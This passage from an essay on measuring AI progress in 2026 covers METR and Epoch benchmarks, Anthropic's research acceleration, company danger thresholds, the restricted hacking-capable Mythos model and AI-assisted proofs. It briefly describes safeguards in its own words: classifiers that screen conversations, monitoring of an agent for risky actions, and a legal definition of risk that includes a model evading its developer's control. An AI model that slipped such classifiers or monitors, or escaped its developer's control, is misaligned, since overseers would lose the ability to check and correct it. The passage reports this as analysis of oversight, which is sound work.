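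METR also warns against treating an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do someone's job for a day. The people it times know as little about the project as a new hire or freelancer would, so an employee who knows the code well would be faster. The tasks come with clear instructions and a definite measure of success, and agents do worse on messier work. A program can also pass every automatic test and still be so badly organised that nobody would want to maintain it, and agents' results drop substantially when people judge the whole product instead of relying on those tests.

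In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

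Developers train models on code and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers, whereas it can't easily check whether a research question was worth asking. The November results therefore suggest that programmers saw more of what the models could do than most people did, but less of their limits.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks cover a few technical fields. Epoch AI's single-number index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), merges many benchmarks into one scale, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

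$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores. If an old model and a new one share no benchmark, models that took tests in common with both can still link them.

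On the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which had come out in September. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take about four months, but this one took two. A single early gain is weak evidence of a faster trend, though.

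Epoch AI had tested more carefully for a faster trend in April, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Its researchers took the results up to a cut-off and fitted eight kinds of curve to them, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They used each curve to predict the next six months and compared the predictions with what had happened. They then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that matches the past closely but predicts badly.

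Three of the four measures Epoch AI examined had sped up: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictor across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models such as o3. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking it get only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the agents programmers were using. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, and that the three measures that sped up mostly concern programming and mathematics.

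Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, about a year before programmers noticed the change. The 50-step example can explain the delay. Progress sped up in 2024, but the gains had to accumulate before agents became useful for everyday programming. On this account, programmers were right that something important had happened, but any who took it for a break in the models' progress in December 2025 were mistaken.

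The data can't exclude a second, smaller break in late 2025, but its estimated size depends heavily on where the break is placed. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated the change on its own version of the index after adding Claude Mythos Preview, a new model known mainly for its skill at hacking. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is placed at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is placed at Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later. The larger figure rests on about two months of progress, which is too short to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good model.

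Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem in *General capability*. Lewis argues that claims about leaps and slowdowns need a scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as one degree Celsius does for temperature, and that no measure of AI ability has this property. The ECI's units depend on the shape of the curve that Epoch AI chose. Stretching the upper end of the scale would bend a straight trend upwards without changing any model's rank. This is a strong objection to statements such as "progress has doubled". It is weaker against METR's horizon, which is measured in hours, although going from one hour to two may be a different achievement from going from ten to twenty.

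Revenue has natural units, but growth in the combined revenue of several companies can still mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased, even though neither company's growth had sped up. Todd considered it too early to tell whether AI was accelerating.

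Epoch AI gave six models, including the two ranked highest on the ECI, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the organisation's standard for its staff.

### The pace of research inside Anthropic

If coding agents had become very useful, the effect should appear first at the companies that build them, which have the newest models and the most enthusiastic users. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day into shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Because coding is only part of research, research output need not have risen as much. Kwa tried several standard economic models of how the parts of research combine, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a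 researcher's effective output. This assumes that code written in 2026 is as good and as concise as older code, and Karpathy's complaint about bloated programs is a reason to doubt it.

Anthropic had also put the productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means the company would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee get four hours of work done in each hour on the clock, including in meetings, without tiring. According to the post, a gain that large is very unlikely.

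METR staff then spent eleven weeks with Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

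METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

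METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, when programmers noticed the change. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at the company described early signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

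Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement to accept the conclusion, as they had to trust Microsoft's to accept the claims in the "Sparks" paper. METR's judgement is easier to trust because it doesn't sell the product, but it needs Anthropic's goodwill for future access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could put that access at risk.

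METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Judged by their usefulness to AI researchers, the models of late 2026 have probably made a large difference, though they still need researchers to direct them.

### More code, and what comes of it

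*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a more ordinary workplace than an AI company, a medium-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

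The firm reached its goal in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues whose use had not changed that month. They estimated that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, so this method can't show what caused it. AI's total effect is somewhere between a factor of 1.46 and 2.09.

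The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not simply meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Most of the gain in output came without extra working days. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Productive people may also choose to use AI more, so the tools may not account for all of the tripling. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in newer parts of the firm's code. In parts from before 2022, the estimated gain was only 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

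These records cover the same winter as the programmers' testimony. The share of pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-written rose most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5 and ended near 90%, so developers there clearly changed how they worked. Yet AI users' lead over non-users did not grow after Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. This is only weak evidence against a sudden jump in usefulness, because just 36 developers still worked without AI after Opus 4.6, and the comparison misses any benefit that reached both groups, such as automatic code review.

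Review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. People left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That figure would not show slower damage, such as code that nobody at the firm understands any more.

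If usefulness means more merged changes, coding agents passed the cut-off this firm had set for itself. But the load on each reviewer doubled, and the Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. He and colleagues consider the firm close to an ideal case, with no limit on AI spending and plenty of new code, so they present the result as an upper bound on what a typical company should expect.

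Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of software, which is what customers buy, by only 30%. AI has therefore transformed programming if the criterion is activity, but the improvement is good and unspectacular if the criterion is finished products.

The two numbers are compatible if writing code is only part of making software. Suppose it takes 40% of the work behind a release, and agents make that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same. The total time falls to

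$$0.6+\frac{0.4}{2.8}\approx 0.74$$

of its former length, so the team can release about 35% more. Even if agents wrote code instantly, it could release only 67% more until someone also sped up the planning, reviewing and testing. A programmer who spends all day on the part that agents have transformed may well feel that everything has changed, while the firm's customers notice only slightly more frequent updates.

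Counting releases can also miss benefits. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked both how much time they saved with AI and how much more value they created. A researcher might use an agent to build an interactive data display that would have taken too long to build by hand. The display saves no time on work the researcher would otherwise have done, and it never becomes a product, but it may still lead to a better result.

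Economy-wide figures were no more helpful in deciding what had changed that winter. In February 2026, official statistics in Britain and the United States showed little sign that AI was affecting employment, and advertisements for software engineers were rising. METR's Joel Becker pointed out in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* that such statistics lag the economy by some months. The figures available in February could hardly have reflected the effects of models that programmers had started using in November.

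## Claude Mythos Preview and thresholds defined by danger

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but kept it from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The decision did not depend on whether Mythos was AGI. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus called that question "a red herring", because AI can cause harm without being AGI.

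### How companies define dangerous abilities

AI companies had begun to write down in advance which AI abilities would worry them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of a dozen companies. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that version set levels of ability and the protections each one required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before it reached the next level. It dropped this general promise in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole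 industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for each of the three areas it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels" for the same purpose. None of these thresholds mentions AGI.

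| Company | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use catastrophic weapons. Higher: replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones | No threshold | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress |
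| OpenAI | High: helps novices to make known threats. Critical: helps experts to make new and highly dangerous ones | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks many well-defended systems without human help | High: helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. Critical: fully automates AI research |
| Google DeepMind (2025 wording) | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add severe harm | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Makes AI progress much faster than in the past, or automates the work of a research team |

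Most of the biology thresholds concern how much more a person could do with the model than without it. Exam scores are only indirect evidence of this, because a model could answer every question in a biology exam and still fall below the threshold if its users could find the same facts in a library or lacked laboratory skills that text can't teach. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity instead concerns what the model can do by itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but Anthropic's policy gives no figure for how much help counts as significant.

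Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the most exact. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and automation must plausibly account for much of the increase. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods normally each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

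### Which thresholds companies have treated as crossed

| Date | Company | Area | What the company concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Biology, lower threshold | Could not rule it out for Claude Opus 4, so added safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biology, High | Rated ChatGPT Agent as High |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Biology, early warning | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached a warning level set below the threshold |
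| February 2026 | OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Could not rule it out for Astra |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Biology, lower threshold | Acts as though its models have crossed it |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | AI research | Met, on the basis of expected progress |

Few of these entries record a demonstrated ability. Anthropic's August position on biology, as reported by the investment platform Webull, covers only the lower of its two thresholds. OpenAI began planning for the High level in cybersecurity before any model reached it. One reason, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), is that its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies safeguards before a model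 reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, "Tracked Capability Levels", in some areas.

In a 10 November filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI research because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling. But Anthropic does not name the future models in the filing or state how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

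Outsiders had already disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, concluded from METR's published assessment that Anthropic had now crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's estimates, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from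 2.

### The decision to restrict Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The participants, including Mozilla, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business, used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for this work. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the programme as a way to reduce the risks of broad access by giving the model first to the people who defend important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

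No written threshold appears to have required this decision. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, and the policy evaluations in its published assessment of Mythos Preview cover autonomy and chemical and biological risks. The company relied on its own judgement of this model. That let it respond to a danger its thresholds did not cover, but outsiders had no rule to check the decision against, or the later decision to relax it.

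On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, alongside the restricted Mythos 5. The two are configurations of a single new model, and Anthropic (2026) says it released them this way because of the model's powerful capabilities. In Fable 5, programs called classifiers screen conversations for dangerous subjects, and when they detect one, a weaker model handles the request. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't intervene, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they do.

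Anthropic had moved from restricting who could use its strongest model to restricting what most people could use it for. Far more people could benefit, but safety now depended on the classifiers working and staying switched on. Anthropic's record of keeping classifiers on was imperfect. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biology classifiers introduced in May 2025 did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026.

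### What Epoch AI found

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Marcus quoted one sceptic who complained that the company was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. Critics had made a similar complaint about Microsoft's tests of GPT-4. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about Mythos, later put the chance that people had overstated its hacking abilities at "50/50" (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

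Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June. It separates finding a flaw in software from exploiting a known flaw, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. An attacker needs both, while a defender may only need to find the flaw and repair it.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale, using a version of the method behind its general capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). On the central estimates, GPT-5.5 was roughly four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos. Restricting Mythos could therefore give defenders a head start of months, but probably not years.

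Earlier comparisons had shown almost no difference between the two models. Some had used a weaker early version of Mythos, and others benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the April version was clearly better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran it on a simulated attack against a computer network. Mythos completed the whole exercise in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

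The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear, because models already scored near the maximum on every suitable benchmark. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. It is unclear how much of the rise Mythos caused, because Project Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending on the search for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely. The security company AISLE showed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding a new one.

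Curl, a heavily audited software library, was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Curl is unusually clean and can't represent all software, but the result suggests that older tools had left little there for Mythos to find.

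Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws, and that its practical advantage in finding them was probably that it produced fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws matter. Both help a security team that has to check every report by hand. Epoch AI also judged that, if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

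A model can cross a danger threshold even if its abilities are in line with the trend from earlier models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought that Mythos did not break the trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but that it had crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became "quite scary" (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*). If he is right about the trend, Anthropic's case for caution is only slightly weaker, because the danger depends on the level of ability a model reaches, even if progress to that level was no faster than usual.

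### Acting before there is proof

In August 2026 OpenAI faced a similar decision about Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, one day after the company reached that conclusion and while testing continued. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored it for risky actions whenever it was used as an agent.

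A simple calculation shows why a company might do this without proof. Suppose a precaution costs $C$, and that it would prevent a harm $L$ if the model has the dangerous ability. If the probability that the model has the ability is $p$, the precaution prevents an expected harm of $pL$. It is worth taking when

$$pL>C,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose delaying a release by two months would cost $200 million, including the benefits customers would miss. If the model can do what the safety team fears, the delay would prevent $5 billion of harm on average. The delay is worthwhile if the probability that the model has this ability exceeds 200 million / 5 billion, or 4%. If tests leave a 10% chance, the delay would prevent an expected $500 million of harm, so the company should wait even though the model is probably harmless. Extra monitoring that cost $10 million and prevented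 the same harm would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%. A company can therefore reasonably adopt cheap precautions at much lower probabilities than expensive ones.

A company's decision to treat a threshold as crossed is therefore weak evidence that the model has the ability, and anyone who cites it as proof of what AI can do has misread it. If a company followed this rule perfectly and always acted at a probability of 10%, the model would lack the ability nine times out of ten. The decisions would still be sound, just as wearing a seat belt is sensible even if the driver doesn't crash.

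If a rival would release an equally capable model during the delay, the delay might prevent only half the harm, which would raise the required probability from 4% to 8%. This is a numerical version of Anthropic's argument against promising to pause alone. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will delay.

The serious objection is that companies estimate both $C$ and $L$ themselves. They know their own costs fairly well, but nobody has good data on catastrophes that have not occurred. With the same $200 million cost, the delay would be justified at a probability of 0.4% if the estimated harm were $50 billion, but only at 40% if it were $500 million. A company can reach almost any conclusion by choosing a figure in that range. Most of the harm would also fall on other people. A company that counted only the tenth of the $5 billion it expected to pay itself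 would wait only if the probability exceeded 40%.

Companies also write the thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, the company will change the line or find a way to ignore the event. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line, he expects the company to act anyway, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos. Anthropic reworded its higher biology threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the new wording requires a model that can stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the old wording and not the new.

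Outside review is a partial remedy. Anthropic's policy requires it when a risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version. METR's review of the August report shows that an outsider can publicly disagree with the company's conclusion. Google DeepMind's framework provides for less outside review, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

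### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Developers of such models must test them, protect them against theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

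Because that definition is hard to apply, the act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A developer can argue that a model above this threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

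California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not set the level of ability at which a model creates such a risk. Large developers decide where each threshold lies and whether a model has reached it, and they must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set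 and assess these thresholds. GovAI notes that company policies served as a foundation for SB 53 and the European act.

Legislators like computing power because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of adjustable values in the network by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion values and 15 trillion tokens needs

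$$6\times(4\times10^{11})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=3.6\times10^{25}$$

operations, which puts it above the European line and below the Californian one. With similar methods and data, more computation usually makes a model better at predicting text, and better prediction tends to bring broader ability. The figure is thus a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and it spares small developers the cost of testing for dangers their models are unlikely to pose.

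Training computation is a poor measure of what a particular model can do. Training methods improve, so the same ability needs less computation each year. At the threefold yearly improvement in Anthropic's illustration, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take fewer than $10^{25}$ in a little over two years, and a fixed legal threshold would no longer cover it. A small model trained on specialised biological data might be dangerous in that field while staying far below either threshold. Training computation also leaves out what happens after training, such as how long a model reasons before it answers and which tools its harness provides. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a count of training operations can't distinguish the version that Anthropic sold to the public from the one it restricted.

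## Mathematical discoveries in 2026

The thresholds in company policies and laws concern harm. Another criterion is whether a system can discover something important that nobody knew. Bubeck proposed a version of this in 2023, saying that proving a theorem new to mathematicians would be the least ambiguous sign of intelligence. In 2026 AI models proved hundreds of such theorems, some of which settled the most famous open problems in mathematics.

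### Why an open problem is a hard test

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* could not rule out memorisation in GPT-4's exam results, but a model can't have memorised the answer to an open problem, because no mathematician has answered it. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post, illustrates this. A couple of days after a mathematician used Claude to overturn a well-known conjecture, the blogger asked Claude what people used to believe about it, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample.

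The protection isn't complete, because an answer may already be in an old paper, unnoticed, or follow from published results by a short step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that runs from reproducing a published solution towards combining known techniques in ways that can amount to real research. They warn that it can be hard to tell where a given solution belongs.

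Another advantage of a proof is that others can check whether it is correct, whereas the quality of GPT-4's letter from Gandhi was a matter of taste. Many of the 2026 proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, but this is far less work than checking the proof.

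### Points at unit distance

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four pairs. Squashing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five.

With many points, a fine square grid gives many pairs at distance 1. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, each point well away from the edge has 12 partners at distance 1. Four are five steps away along its row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. Better-chosen grids give more partners, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

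OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. The proof uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems beyond whole numbers and fractions. Nine mathematicians verified the proof, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues published a shorter and somewhat more general version. Humans therefore contributed mostly after the discovery. One of the nine, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, called the disproof the first result "produced autonomously by an AI that I find exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

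### The Jacobian counterexample, worked through

The easiest discovery to check came in July. A polynomial map in three dimensions takes three numbers and returns three others, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes volume near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map is locally reversible, so two points that are close enough together never land on the same spot. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible. This is true in one dimension because a graph with the same non-zero slope everywhere is a straight line, which never takes the same value twice.

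Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Terence Tao explains it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With $u=1+xy$, the map sends $(x,y,z)$ to the three numbers

$$u^3z+y^2u(4+3xy)$$

$$y+3xu^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)$$

$$2x-3x^2y-x^3z$$

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture says that no two points can share a destination. But the point $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ goes to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, since every term with an $x$ or a $y$ in it vanishes. Now take $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$. Here $xy=-\tfrac32$ and $u=-\tfrac12$, so the three results are

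$$-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14,\qquad -\tfrac{12}{8}+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0,\qquad 2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0$$

The image is the same, and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ also maps to it. The conjecture is false in three dimensions, and therefore in all higher ones. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Anyone can check this in a few minutes, but finding it was much harder. The determinant of a map of this degree could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

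There is a reason why it works, which mathematicians pieced together afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and different pairs can give the same cubic:

$$(t-1)(t^2-5t+6)=(t-2)(t^2-4t+3)=(t-3)(t^2-3t+2)$$

So the product doesn't determine the factors, although it does if only small changes to a given pair are allowed. If the first pair changes slightly, so that the roots of the product move from 1, 2 and 3 to 1.01, 2 and 3, the linear factor must still be the one whose root is near 1. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not overall, a combination the conjecture ruled out.

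The next step is to turn this into a map of three-dimensional space. A linear and a quadratic factor have five coefficients between them. One condition fixes how the factors are scaled and another restricts their product, which leaves a curved space of three dimensions. Remarkably, polynomial formulas can flatten this into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verified this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

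Fable contributed the map, and people explained it. Alpöge's announcement also credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). The paper also confirmed the result with a second proof-checking program. The central idea needs little more than school algebra, so a lack of advanced tools can't fully explain why specialists had missed it.

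### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers grow. Riemann linked their distribution to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all these points, apart from an easily described set, lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes up to any large number stays very close to a simple estimate.

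In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line. Claude failed, but it improved the known lower bound on the fraction of these zeros that lie on the line (Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026)). In October, OpenAI released a proof that no nontrivial zero is more than 3/8 from the line. Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance is less than 1/2.

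On 20 November, Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, working with internal Claude models. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof covers a generalised version and runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers by the next day. Alpöge had a larger part in this proof than anyone had in the unit distance proof, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

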